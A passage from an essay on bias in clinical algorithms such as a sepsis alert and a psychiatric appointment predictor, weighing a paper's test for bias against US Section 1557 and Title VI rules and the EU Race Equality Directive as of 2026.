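In the paper's version of the Singapore case, no one can call the tool biased under the test, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the gap between 97 and 100 per cent is unjust. They could call it biased if it found only 89 per cent of cases in the first group, against the graders' 90. Doctors would then be giving those patients less than the standard of care, which is wrong under every reasonable theory. Even libertarians would object, because patients expect the normal standard and the doctor would be deceiving them.

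The sepsis alert is harder to classify. It detects 60 per cent of cases among patients who need an interpreter. Nurses used to detect 55 per cent in that group, 65 per cent among other patients and 63 per cent overall. The alert meets the standard of care if the standard is the nurses' past rate for patients who need an interpreter, but falls short if it is their rate for other patients or for all patients. Under the first standard, a hospital could defend a poor service to this group on the ground that it had always been poor.

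The argument is also less of a problem for hospital reviews than for public rules. The paper exempts a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release. A hospital reviewing its own alert is in much the same position, unlike an ethics committee that makes demands of others or a government that writes a regulation.

Relational complaints fare better in the argument than one might expect. The paper counts disrespect, along with harm, among the considerations that make it unreasonable to deny that direct discrimination is wrong. Someone who rejects equal shares may still agree that staff should not disbelieve patients because of where they come from. But the test requires lower accuracy, so it would never apply to the appointment tool that accurately predicts which psychiatric patients will miss their slots, and public officials would need another word for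 what is wrong with that tool.

The strongest reply is that hospitals exercise power too. The 2,000 patients never chose the alert and cannot opt out of it. If people with power must give reasons that those subject to it could not reasonably reject, the hospital owes its patients such reasons before anyone demands that it change. The rule of choosing the least demanding theory protects whoever already runs the tool, and patients could reasonably disagree with that rule.

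### American and European rules in late 2026

American law also has a dispute about how far public rules should reach. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's text is in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

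The rule also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify (full text reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, 2024). La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) give May 2025 as the compliance deadline and ask for standardised guidance on matters such as variables that stand in for protected traits. HHS confirmed in a letter that the rule does not prescribe steps for identifying the risks.

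The duties would cover the kidney equation, which used race openly. A pulse oximeter has no input for race, nor does a mole tool that receives only a photograph, so nobody would have to identify them or look for discrimination in them, although the general ban still applies. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition of a tool includes simple charts as well as software but excludes tools for scheduling patients. The appointment tool would therefore probably fall outside the specific duties, although the ban on disability discrimination would still apply to the hospital.

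In July 2026 HHS stopped treating unequal effects as a violation of a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour and national origin. Only intentional discrimination now counts as a violation, though the department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, explains that the change took effect immediately and applies only to Title VI. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred individuals from suing over unequal effects under Title VI.

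Section 1557 may still be affected. Its rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations. If those regulations no longer prohibit unequal effects, the protection on race that section 1557 takes from them is probably weaker too. Under the rule, though, the list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban, so lawyers can argue either way. In October 2025, a federal court also struck down gender identity provisions of the 2024 rule. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those provisions but that the core protections remained in force.

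The July change also affects remedies. LeadingAge notes that HHS removed a provision that had let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. A hospital that lowers a threshold only for Black patients now has more reason to get legal advice, even if the lower threshold would save lives. Changing the target or adding care for everyone with incomplete notes carries less legal risk.

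An American hospital with the sepsis alert would have a more immediate problem under the section 1557 rule, which requires reasonable steps to give patients with limited English meaningful access to care. Any interpreting this requires must be free, accurate and timely. A hospital that routinely assesses such patients without interpreters may be breaking the rule whatever its software does. Hospitals with at least fifteen employees must also have a written grievance procedure and keep records of grievances for three years, which a reviewer could check for complaints.

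European Union law gives more weight to effects but protects fewer traits in health care. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 applies to health care and prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. If a patient establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital has to prove there was none. The EU's general directive on age and disability discrimination covers only work, so patients with a psychiatric diagnosis would usually have to rely on national law.

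Under the directive, patients who need an interpreter could argue that the sepsis alert disadvantages particular ethnic groups. Finding sepsis is a legitimate aim, but the hospital would struggle to show that its method was necessary, because it could have called interpreters. The patients might also struggle to prove the disadvantage, since many European hospitals do not record ethnicity and so have no figures for comparing ethnic groups.

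EU judges have also considered what a practice expresses. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. Its meters elsewhere were at about head height. The court described the practice as offensive and stigmatising, and expected the Bulgarian judges to weigh this when deciding whether the company could justify it. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the court held that the directive could protect her too.

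Neither system gives patients everything that Giovanola and Tiribelli think they are owed. The American rule on decision support tools does not require a hospital to tell patients that it uses one. The European directive requires the hospital to justify its practice once somebody brings a case, but a patient who has never heard of the "unreliable history" mark is unlikely to bring one.
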